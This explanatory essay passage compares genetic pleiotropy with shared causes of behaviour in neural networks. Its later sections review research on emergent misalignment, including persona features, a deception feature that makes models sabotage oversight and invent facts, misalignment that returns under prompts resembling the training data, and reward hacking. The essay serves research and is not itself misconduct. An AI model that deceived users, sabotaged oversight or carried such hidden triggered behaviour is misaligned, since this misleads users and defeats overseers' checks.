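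They do not contradict the version that Kacser and Burns proposed. An experiment with 41 lines, each measured twice, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting variance among lines at the 5 per cent level only if that variance is at least about 60 per cent of the variance between repeated measurements. It would miss many smaller effects, just as the tests of single pairs of traits in these flies probably missed shared variation that appeared in sets of five.

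So the evidence supports the view that a mutation affects some traits much more than others. It cannot show whether the mutation's effects on the remaining traits are zero or just small.

### What counts as a trait

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would have to decide which traits to count. Zhang points out that nobody would count a tree's height and twice its height as two traits, but it is less clear whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms should count as two. Researchers usually count every trait they measure separately unless two are perfectly correlated, so adding ten more measurements of the same organ can make a gene look much more pleiotropic.

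Paaby and Rockman give a harder case, in which the choice of measurements determines which of two mutations appears more pleiotropic. One mutation lengthens two parts of the body in proportion, and the other lengthens only one of them. If a biologist measures the two lengths, the first mutation appears more pleiotropic. But if the biologist measures one length and the ratio between the two, the first mutation changes only the length, while the second may change both the length and the ratio.

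They also distinguish three meanings of pleiotropy. The first concerns how many biochemical functions a gene's product has, the second how many features of the organism a mutation changes, and the third how many components of fitness the mutation affects. There can be pleiotropy in one sense but not in another. For example, a mutation that changes only the amount of one transporter protein in a yeast cell may help the cell in one environment and harm it in another, so that a single physical change affects two components of fitness. Conversely, a mutation may disrupt only one of the two functions of a gene's product.

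Zhang and Wagner objected to this division in a published letter. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *Pleiotropy*, replied that they cared less about the labels than about the mistake the labels were meant to prevent, which is using data about one kind of pleiotropy to test a theory about another. Counts of skeletal features, for instance, provide little evidence about Fisher's axes unless someone can show how those features contribute to fitness.

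The two sides also disagreed about genes that an organism cannot live without. The yeast studies left these out, because a strain without such a gene dies before anyone can measure it. Paaby and Rockman noted that the yeast collection has 1,105 of them, and argued that they are as pleiotropic as a gene can be, since a dead cell differs from a living one in every trait. Adding them to the 4,718 strains in the cell-shape study would put nearly a fifth of all genes at the maximum count, and the L-shaped graph would become U-shaped.

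Zhang and Wagner replied that these deletions are uninformative because they cannot contribute to evolution. Paaby and Rockman took this as support for their own view, because if pleiotropy constrains evolution, we should expect some mutations to be too pleiotropic to survive. But a deletion can be lethal without having many separate effects. Losing one essential enzyme kills the cell, and every other difference follows from its death. Counting such a gene as affecting all 254 features of cell shape therefore reveals little about whether those features share genes in living yeast. Milder mutations in essential genes would be more informative, but Paaby and Rockman say that such data do not exist.

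### Human traits and the omnigenic model

The omnigenic model, proposed in 2017, revived the debate in human genetics. Association studies had found that thousands of variants influence many common traits, often in genes with no obvious connection to those traits. According to the model, a trait depends directly on a limited set of core genes, but genes in the same cell regulate one another through dense networks. Almost any gene active in a relevant tissue therefore has some small effect on the core genes, and through them on the trait. In the model, these indirect effects together account for most of the inherited variation.

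The omnigenic model is somewhat narrower than universal pleiotropy, although Barbitoff and colleagues treat "omnigenic" as another name for it. The model implies that two traits that depend on the same tissue share a very large number of genes, most of them with weak effects, but it does not require a gene that is active only in the eye to affect the liver.

Barbitoff and colleagues think that recent work favours modular pleiotropy, because most mutations have a modest number of effects and because sets of genes tend to affect sets of related traits. But Hill and Zhang reproduced both observations with models in which every locus affects every trait, so these observations alone can't be used to distinguish modular from universal pleiotropy.

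Estimates for humans also depend heavily on how traits are defined. Watanabe and colleagues (2019) used data from the UK Biobank, a study of about half a million people, and treated traits from different domains as independent. They reported signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the genome. Barbitoff and colleagues had earlier grouped traits by how strongly they correlate across people, and found pleiotropy in only 5.4 per cent of the genome. Both figures describe statistical pleiotropy, in which neighbouring variants can make one region appear to affect several traits.

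Barbitoff and colleagues (2025) compared four data sources. Two use standard lists of terms to record the symptoms of inherited disorders in humans and of mutations in mice. The other two, the UK Biobank and the Finnish project FinnGen, are association studies of common traits and diseases. For these, the researchers grouped correlated traits into clusters.

| Source | Genes with at least one association | Median per gene | Genes with only one broad category or cluster |
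|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited disorders in humans | 4,999 | 11 terms | 6% |
| Mutations in mice | 12,834 | 4 terms | 12.5% |
| UK Biobank | 6,469 | 1 cluster | 59.7% |
| FinnGen | 5,650 | 2 clusters | 40.7% |

The medians are not directly comparable, because one cluster can contain many traits that would have separate terms in the other lists. The kinds of mutation also differ. Inherited disorders often result from rare mutations that disable a gene, whereas association studies mostly detect common variants with small effects. A variant that slightly reduces a gene's activity in one tissue may affect far fewer traits than the loss of the whole gene.

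If some genes were simply more pleiotropic than others, they should rank similarly in every source. The number of traits per gene correlated at only 0.26 between humans and mice, and did not correlate significantly between inherited disorders in humans and either association study. Highly pleiotropic genes did share some features across the sources, such as activity in more tissues. In the data on inherited disorders, the typical highly pleiotropic gene was active in 30 tissues. A gene that is active in many tissues has more opportunities to affect different traits, but researchers may also have studied such genes more thoroughly.

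### Which effects matter to fitness

Zhang proposes a threshold for when an effect is large enough to matter in evolution. Natural selection can influence the fate of a mutation only if the mutation's effect on fitness exceeds about 1/N, where N is the effective population size. Below that, drift is stronger. If a proportional change E in a trait changes fitness by kE, where k now stands for the importance of the trait, then E must exceed about 1/(kN).

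In a species with an N of one million and a trait with a k of 0.1, a change of 0.001 per cent is enough for natural selection to act on. Almost no experiment could detect such a small change, so studies will miss many effects that are subject to selection. But in a mammal with an N of 100,000, a 1 per cent change in a trait with a k of 0.0001 changes fitness by only one part in a million, a tenth of the minimum for selection to act on. An experiment might easily detect this effect, although it hardly matters to evolution. The number of significant effects is therefore a poor guide to the number that matter to fitness.

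Paaby and Rockman and their critics disagreed partly about effects too small to reach statistical significance. Paaby and Rockman think the evidence clearly shows that such effects can be biologically important. Zhang's calculation supports them, at least for important traits in large populations. Both sides wanted methods that measure pleiotropy without a significance threshold.

One such method measures the total harm from a mutation's side effects without identifying the traits involved. *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects* (Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues, 2022) used fruit fly populations that had adapted to a hot laboratory for 110 generations. The populations had reached similar fertility, but with partly different alleles. Christodoulaki and colleagues mixed pairs of populations in proportions of 15 to 85 and followed the alleles for 29 more generations.

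They reasoned that if the favoured alleles had harmful side effects, these would probably be at least partly recessive. If every fly in the smaller group carries only a particular allele and the larger group lacks it, then after random mating 85 per cent of its copies are paired with a different allele, which masks the side effects. For an allele found only in the larger group, the figure is 15 per cent. Alleles from the smaller group should therefore have a temporary advantage, and they did become more common in all the mixtures. The increase was spread across the whole genome and was greater when the two populations differed more. Yet the estimated harm from the side effects was much smaller than the benefit the alleles had brought during adaptation.

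Christodoulaki and colleagues conclude that pleiotropy is widespread but weak, but linkage could also explain their result. As a favoured allele spread through one of the original populations, it could have carried along harmful recessive alleles at neighbouring loci, and mixing the populations would mask those as well. The experiment therefore measures the combined harm from side effects and hitchhiking, and pleiotropy alone could do less harm.

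Small harmful side effects in alleles that have already spread are also weak evidence about mutations in general. *Two steps forward -- one step back* explains why. A mutation with a direct benefit s and side effects that reduce fitness by x can spread through selection only if x is less than s. If s is small, all values of x between zero and s are about equally common, so these mutations lose half of their benefit on average. Drift eliminates most new mutations, and those with a larger net benefit are more likely to escape it, so the average x among mutations that spread is only s/3. Most mutations could have much more harmful side effects, and an experiment on successful alleles would not detect them.

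A side effect can also matter in some environments and not in others. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied 292 yeast mutants that had evolved in a medium with little glucose. Most had a single mutation that helped them there, often in one of the same few genes. The researchers gave each mutant a DNA barcode, grew the mutants together with their ancestor in 45 environments, and calculated each mutant's fitness from the change in its barcode's frequency.

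They did not measure any traits directly. If the mutations affected fitness through only one trait, a mutant that changed that trait twice as much would gain or lose about twice as much fitness in every environment, and all the mutants would show the same pattern. Each additional trait that affects fitness allows another independent pattern. The number of patterns needed to predict the mutants' fitness therefore estimates the number of traits involved, although the inferred traits are mathematical combinations and may not match anything a biologist would name.

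A few patterns predicted fitness well in environments close to the one where the mutants had evolved. But some patterns that hardly mattered there became important in very different environments. High salt concentrations, for instance, severely harmed mutants that lacked a working copy of *PDE2* or *IRA1*, two genes that restrain the same growth pathway. The *PDE2* mutants did slightly worse than the *IRA1* mutants in potassium chloride (−3.3 against −3.0 on the researchers' fitness scale) but better in sodium chloride (−3.4 against −4.2). If both mutations had acted through a single trait, the ratio between their losses should have been the same in both salts, apart from measurement error.

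Kinsler and colleagues describe the mutations as locally modular and globally pleiotropic. In the original environment, a few of the mutations' effects account for nearly all of their benefit, so a researcher who worked only there would conclude that pleiotropy is limited. The other effects were also present there, but became important when the environment changed.

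## Locating shared components in a neural network

Two behaviours of a neural network can also be correlated, and researchers can look for a shared cause in the network, much as geneticists look for a shared gene. Researchers can read and change every number in the network, which makes experiments far easier than in genetics, but they have no agreed list of its parts comparable to a gene map.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

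A language model is a neural network that generates text one short piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it calculates from those weights and the input text, so they change with the text.

The calculation passes through a series of layers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares this to a jury that works in relays, where each day's panel reads the notes on a shared table and adds its own. The table corresponds to the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones.

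Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller dataset. Many researchers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

### What corresponds to a gene

| Genetics | Neural network | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | All the weights | Nothing marks where one "gene" ends and the next begins |
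| Locus | A component such as an attention head, or a direction in the activations | Loci match only between networks with a common origin |
| Allele | The form a component takes in one version of the network | Weights vary continuously |
| Mutation | A change to the weights, for instance by fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and not at random |
| Population | A set of versions fine-tuned from one network | Researchers choose the versions, which do not mate |
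| Trait | How often a version shows a behaviour on fixed prompts | The rate depends on the prompts and on who judges the answers |
| Cells of one clone | Repeated responses from one version to one prompt | Responses differ only through random choices of words |

Two mice have the same gene at the same place because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Two networks fine-tuned from the same network have corresponding components in the same places for a similar reason. Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so the fourth attention head in layer 21 of one has no particular relation to the fourth head in layer 21 of another. Networks also don't recombine unless a researcher combines their weights or training data.

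Interventions are easier to make and repeat in a neural network than in an organism. Even in yeast, a gene swap takes several steps and can fail. In a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change, keep everything else identical, and then undo the change.

### Adding and removing a direction

The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a pattern in that list. If h is the list and d is a direction of length 1, a researcher can add the direction with strength α, or remove it:

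Adding: h′ = h + αd

Removing: h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here h·d is the amount of d already present. If adding d makes two behaviours more common and removing it makes both rarer, d is a candidate shared cause. Adding or removing d is more like injecting or blocking a gene's product than replacing the gene, because the network's weights stay the same.

One way to find a direction is to average the activations over responses that show a behaviour and subtract the average over responses that do not. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers guess what the feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly.

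### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour produces many others, is called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

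To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, then added each to the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

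According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 by subtracting averages to find a direction. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different fine-tuned models made them more aligned.

A single misalignment score could still combine several behaviours with separate causes, so Wang and colleagues measured some behaviours separately. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. In another experiment, a feature associated with deception made the model more likely to claim it had used unavailable tools, sabotage oversight, and invent facts. The toxic persona feature increased only the last two. These results are closer to a test of pleiotropy than a single score is, and they suggest that each feature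 affects several behaviours and that the behaviours affected by different features partly overlap.

### Replications in other models

The basic effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in four model families, including two large Qwen models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search for features in four smaller models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They picked 126 features that had changed after fine-tuning and whose descriptions seemed relevant, and 25 of these caused misalignment when added. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed most produced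 almost no misaligned answers.

How much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused. A large change therefore only identifies a candidate for testing, as a marker's association with a trait does.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran an experiment closer to a gene swap. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far a head's output moved the original model's activations towards a misaligned direction when placed in that model. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such head would be about 1 in 1,000.

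Next they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, much as a geneticist might restore an ancestral allele.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

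Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. On average, the transplants restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the copy's own heads.

The heads contribute to misalignment, but the tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from one model and used the same random seed. A head's output also depends on everything earlier in the network, so the changed weights may lie elsewhere. The experiment shows that three kinds of training act through some of the same heads, but not that one head affects two behaviours. Showing that would require scoring separate behaviours after replacing each head.

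### A challenge from eight behaviours

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They did not look inside the networks. Two recent models hardly changed. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase in bad behaviour, Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, compared with 0.565 for the most affected model.

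Among pairs of fine-tuned versions with the same score on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Discrimination had risen by 0.18 after training on insecure code, and deception by 0.31 after training on bad mathematics, but the original questions detected no misalignment in either case.

Even so, the eight behaviours mostly rose together. A single pattern accounted for 77.5 per cent of the variation, and the next two, dominated by deception and by weapons, for 9.8 and 4.1 per cent. To express this as an effective number of dimensions, Domingues and colleagues used

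(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance that one pattern accounts for. The result would be 8 if the behaviours varied independently and 1 if they always rose together. It was 1.63.

Unequal susceptibility to fine-tuning could produce the same correlations as a shared cause. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating the correlations, so the results reflect how the eight models differed after the same training. If fine-tuning changes some models more than others, all eight behaviours will correlate across models even if each has its own component. Mutation-accumulation lines with unequal numbers of mutations can show a false correlation for the same reason. Qwen3.8-27B may be an example of unequal susceptibility, because fine-tuning modified the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

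### One grammar mechanism for many languages

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because researchers can specify exactly what a component should do. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studies three constructions across fifteen languages in four models, although not every language has every construction. One is subject-verb agreement, as in "the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are".

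For each language, they searched for a direction that carries the singular or plural. If b is the list of activations for the singular sentence, s is the list for the plural one and a is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a.

The intervention gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along the direction a and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers adjusted a until this change made the model prefer "are" to "is". They then applied the direction learned from English to Italian, Bulgarian and the other languages. If it also switches the verb in another language, agreement in that language and in English shares at least part of a mechanism.

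Directions transferred between languages for all three constructions in all four models. They transferred significantly better between languages than to other constructions or to sentences paired with unrelated words, so the method can tell some mechanisms apart. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

A direction might have encoded translations of particular words instead of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by using new words in two of the constructions, and the directions generally still worked. They also argue that word translation would not explain why transfer depends on grammatical similarity. That argument is weaker, because languages with similar grammar also tended to share more vocabulary in their data. Their method shows only that a direction can control agreement, not how the rest of the mechanism works.

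### When one direction contains two mechanisms

A direction can contain two mechanisms, just as a QTL can contain two genes. If misaligned answers tend to be both cruel and false, subtracting averages gives a direction that combines the two traits. Adding that direction will increase both, even if the network represents them separately.

Two separate directions can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose behaviour 1 depends only on the amount of direction d in the activations, and behaviour 2 only on the amount of direction e. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between d and e, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding d with strength α raises the amount of e by αρ. If ρ is 0.9, adding d to change behaviour 1 also raises the amount of e, by 90 per cent as much as it raises the amount of d. Geneticists face the same problem with markers near a causal variant.

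A researcher who has found both directions can separate them by adding d − ρe, which leaves the amount of e unchanged. Scaled to length 1, this new direction affects behaviour 1 with a strength of √(1 − ρ²), compared with 1 for d. Matching the effect of d therefore takes 2.3 times as much of the new direction if ρ is 0.9, and 7.1 times as much if ρ is 0.99. Strong interventions tend to make a model incoherent, which limits how well this method can separate mechanisms whose directions are similar.

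Partial transfer between languages could therefore come from one shared direction or from separate directions at a small angle to each other. The same uncertainty applies to the features for misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features were significantly more similar to one another than the directions of random features were, though not identical.

A more detailed catalogue of features might help, but it would not be fixed. Boguraev and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders find different features from one training run to the next, and seemingly meaningful features even in untrained networks.

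### When a backup hides the cause

Removing a component may not reveal its role if another component does the same job. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is common in language models, where several combinations of components may each be enough for a task, so that no one combination is necessary.

| | Add A | Remove A | Remove A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone causes both behaviours | Both rise | Both fall | Both fall |
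| A and B can each cause both | Both rise | Little change | Both fall |
| A causes behaviour 1, B causes behaviour 2 | Only behaviour 1 rises | Only behaviour 1 falls | Both fall |

In the second row, a researcher who removed only A would wrongly conclude that A causes neither behaviour. Removing A and B together overcomes the redundancy but gives the same result in every row, so it cannot show whether either component affects both behaviours. Researchers therefore need to test components both singly and together. They cannot test every combination, even if each experiment takes little compute, because 368 attention heads form about 55 billion sets of five.

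In Gemma 2, three features each caused a different kind of misaligned answer to the same prompt: fantasies of world domination, rigid views on gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably realign the fine-tuned models, so a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be the one that fine-tuning used.

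A behaviour can also disappear while its cause remains. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but the misalignment returned on two of the eight questions when they added a prompt that resembled the original coding data. The mutations in Kinsler and colleagues' yeast likewise had effects that mattered only in a different environment.

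### Comparing responses within one model

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues' comparison of cloned cells suggests a test that requires no knowledge of a network's components. A researcher would give one fine-tuned version of the network the same prompt many times and calculate the correlation between two behaviours across its responses (r_W). The researcher would then calculate the correlation between the two behaviours' average rates across many versions (r_B).

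Suppose that versions that flatter more also make more false claims. If a temporary state, such as acting like a dishonest character, causes both behaviours, responses that flatter should also tend to contain false claims, so r_W should be high. If r_B is high but r_W is near zero, the connection comes from differences between versions. Fine-tuning might have changed two separate components because flattery and falsehood occurred together in the data, or it might have changed one component that affects both behaviours by a constant amount in every response. As in yeast, the comparison could not distinguish these two explanations.

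To estimate r_W, the researcher must score both behaviours in the same response or conversation. Separate responses are independent random draws, so r_W would be zero for any network if the behaviours were scored separately. Domingues and colleagues used different prompts for each behaviour, so their data cannot provide r_W. Within one response, however, a model generates each word from the text before it, so an early false claim may lead to later flattery. This would be the equivalent of vertical pleiotropy.

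The prompt has to stay the same because differences between prompts can hide or create a correlation. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) gives an example from a study of errors in many languages. A measure of how a model represents topics often had a moderate or strong negative correlation with accuracy within individual languages, but only a weak one when the researchers pooled the languages.

Nobody appears to have compared r_W with r_B for two behaviours in a language model. The closest work is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), which covers only r_B. The study used prompts, examples and further training to produce 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, then measured which traits varied together across the variants. The traits fell into three groups, and the pattern was nearly the same in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92,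 where 1 is identical. Because each set of variants came from a single model, differences in susceptibility between models could not have produced the correlations. But two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so the three results are not fully independent.

Correlations across models can also reflect how researchers measure the traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models on a personality questionnaire in which some statements indicate a trait and others indicate its opposite. Most of the variation among models came from a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale, whatever the statement, whereas most of the variation among people came from the traits. Such a tendency would make unrelated traits correlate across models, so a study of r_B would need both questions where a higher answer raises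 the trait score and questions where it lowers the score.

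## Breaking up co-occurrence in training data and weights

Neural networks do not reproduce sexually, so a researcher needs a substitute for recombination. One option is to train the starting network again on data in which two traits that used to appear together vary independently. Another is to combine the weights of related networks.

### Four kinds of training example

Suppose again that flattery and falsehood usually appeared together in a network's fine-tuning examples. A researcher can sort the examples by whether they contain flattery, falsehood, both or neither, and then change the proportions.

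| Training example | Correlated data | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and false | 45% | 25% |
| Flattering only | 5% | 25% |
| False only | 5% | 25% |
| Neither | 45% | 25% |

Flattery and falsehood each appear in half of the examples in both datasets, so only the association between them differs. D is 0.2 in the correlated data and zero in the independent data. The researcher removes the association in one step, whereas recombination would take hundreds of generations to remove it between tightly linked loci.

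The researcher then fine-tunes one copy of the starting network on each dataset. Next, the researcher trains both copies to flatter more, using examples that make no factual claims, and counts the false claims each copy makes. The starting network should get the same extra training as a control. Comparing the two copies' answers before this extra training would reveal little, because networks reproduce patterns in their training data. The copy trained on correlated data will combine flattery with falsehood more often, whether it uses one component for both or a separate component for each.

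| What connects the two behaviours | False claims: starting network | False claims: copy with correlated data | False claims: copy with independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared component that existed from the start | Rise | Rise | Rise, perhaps less |
| A shared component that formed because the behaviours co-occurred | No change | Rise | No change |
| Nothing (separate components) | No change | No change | No change |

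The rise in the top right cell may be smaller because training on examples with only one behaviour makes the network less likely to use a component that always produces both. A shared component that existed from the start resembles pleiotropy, and separate components resemble linkage disequilibrium. A component that forms because of co-occurrence has no counterpart in genetics, since two alleles do not merge into one gene however often they occur together.

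### Experiments that include some of these conditions

No published experiment seems to include all of these conditions, but several include some of them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two behaviours. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of just one behaviour, such as the rubber-duck style, and tested for the other.

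Neither stage of training alone produced the other behaviour. After both stages, it appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character and the model. The effect was also specific to the behaviour described in the documents. For example, one character studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning on an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead rarely produced the wish to conquer. Across the three characters, such substitutes produced the other behaviour at most 10 per cent of the time, compared with at least 49 per cent for the documented behaviour.

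This is good evidence that training data can connect two previously unconnected behaviours. But for a character who loves owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents also specified that anyone without one preference lacks the other. The models may therefore have learned a stated rule instead of a statistical association. The main experiments also lack a comparison in which each behaviour belongs to a different character.

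Hahm and colleagues also added the activation direction for one behaviour, and the other behaviour appeared in up to 60 to 90 per cent of answers. When they first removed the other behaviour's direction from the one they added, the other behaviour still appeared in up to 60 to 80 per cent. Overlap between the two directions therefore cannot fully explain the connection.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to make two traits independent. Some documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. None paired the duck style with whisky, yet fine-tuning on the duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers. A researcher who varies two traits independently must also look for a third trait that accompanies both.

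Other researchers have varied the strength of the association. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, agents learned to run to the end and often missed coins placed elsewhere. They made this mistake less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. A small departure from perfect association can therefore be enough for a network to separate the cues, at least when there are only two.

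A comparison of two datasets also needs several training runs on each, because results can vary between runs. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers favoured option A often went on to choose A in an unbiased test. How soon this bias appeared and how strong it became differed between models and between runs of the same model.

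Traits that always occur together in training data can still be separated. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they tested this model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead left the Spanish but not the capitals.

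Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. GPT-4.1 could presumably already write in Spanish without capitals and in capitals without Spanish, which would make these traits unusually easy to separate. The method may also hide a trait without removing it. In models trained this way on insecure code, some later prompts still brought out misaligned behaviour, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests whether prompts can bring back the capitals too.

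### Combining the weights of related networks

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average each weight with its counterpart. Task arithmetic works with changes in weights instead. If θ₀ is the list of weights in the starting network and θ₁ is the list after fine-tuning, the change is Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. A researcher can combine the changes from two versions:

θ = θ₀ + k₁Δ₁ + k₂Δ₂.

A negative k subtracts a change. Evolutionary merging tries many values of k, often different ones for different layers, keeps the mixtures that do best on a test, and varies those again.

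Averaging a fine-tuned network's weights with those of the starting network does not alone separate two behaviours. If Δ₁, the weight change from fine-tuning, is the sum of one change that causes flattery and another that causes false claims, averaging halves both. A researcher who also has a version trained only to flatter can subtract that version's weight change from Δ₁. If the network then flatters less but makes as many false claims as before, the behaviours are at least partly separate. If false claims also become rarer, the behaviours may share a component, or the two changes may overlap.

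Averaging works when the error stays low all along the straight line between two sets of weights, which is often true of versions fine-tuned from the same network. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify small pictures, many of which contained a box whose position revealed the correct class, then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. The error usually stayed low along the line from the old weights to the new ones when the fine-tuning learning rate was small or medium, but rose sharply in between when it was large.

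Before averaging the weights of independently trained networks, researchers reorder one network's neurons so that neurons with similar activity are in the same positions. They need this extra step because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. For example, suppose two tiny networks both calculate x − y. In the first, neuron 1 passes on x, neuron 2 passes on y, and the output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. In the second, the neurons swap roles, so the output is neuron 2 minus neuron 1. If we average the weights without reordering, both neurons pass on (x + y)/2, but each neuron's output weights, 1 and −1, average to zero, so the merged network always returns zero.

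Lubana and colleagues found that, even after reordering, no straight line of low error connected networks that relied on the box to networks trained without it, although curved paths did. They conjecture that two networks without such a straight line between them must rely on different features of the input. This seriously limits recombination as a test, because it is informative only when the parents differ, and averaging networks that work differently may produce one that performs poorly.

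Swapping blocks of weights looks more like recombination. A researcher could divide the layers of two fine-tuned versions of a model into eight blocks and build all 256 combinations of blocks from the two versions. Measuring flattery and falsehood in each combination would show which blocks affect each behaviour, much as a cross locates QTLs. Even if both behaviours depended on the same block, they could depend on different components within it.

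A block of weights is less self-contained than a chromosome segment. Each layer works on activations from earlier layers, so a block may work badly after layers from another network. A hybrid network may therefore lose a behaviour even though the component that produces it is intact. A crossover also usually falls between genes, whereas a network component may span several blocks. Both problems should be smaller when the combined networks have changed little from a common starting network.

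Researchers can also split a change in weights by size instead of by layer. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) rewrote the changes from fine-tuning as sums of simple patterns and removed the smallest ones. On a dataset of online comments, this made the models up to five times less dependent on a misleading cue and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The effects of the task and the cue on the weights were therefore partly separable, even though the two had occurred together in training.

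### When co-occurrence becomes a mechanism

The main difference from genetics is that recombination changes which alleles occur together but not their effects, while training can turn an association in the data into a shared mechanism. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why a shared mechanism could help a language model. A writer's traits tend to persist from one text to the next, so inferring them makes the writer's text easier to predict. If people who flatter in the training text also tend to lie, a network may do better by representing an insincere writer than by predicting the two behaviours separately.

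*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides evidence that models connect habits to characters in this way. The researchers fine-tuned language models on stories in which helpful characters mention bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters mention crows. Afterwards, the helpful assistant tended to mention bees in ordinary conversations. Instructing the models to be unhelpful made them more likely to adopt the habits of unhelpful characters. Co-occurrence in the stories had connected an arbitrary habit to a disposition the models already had.

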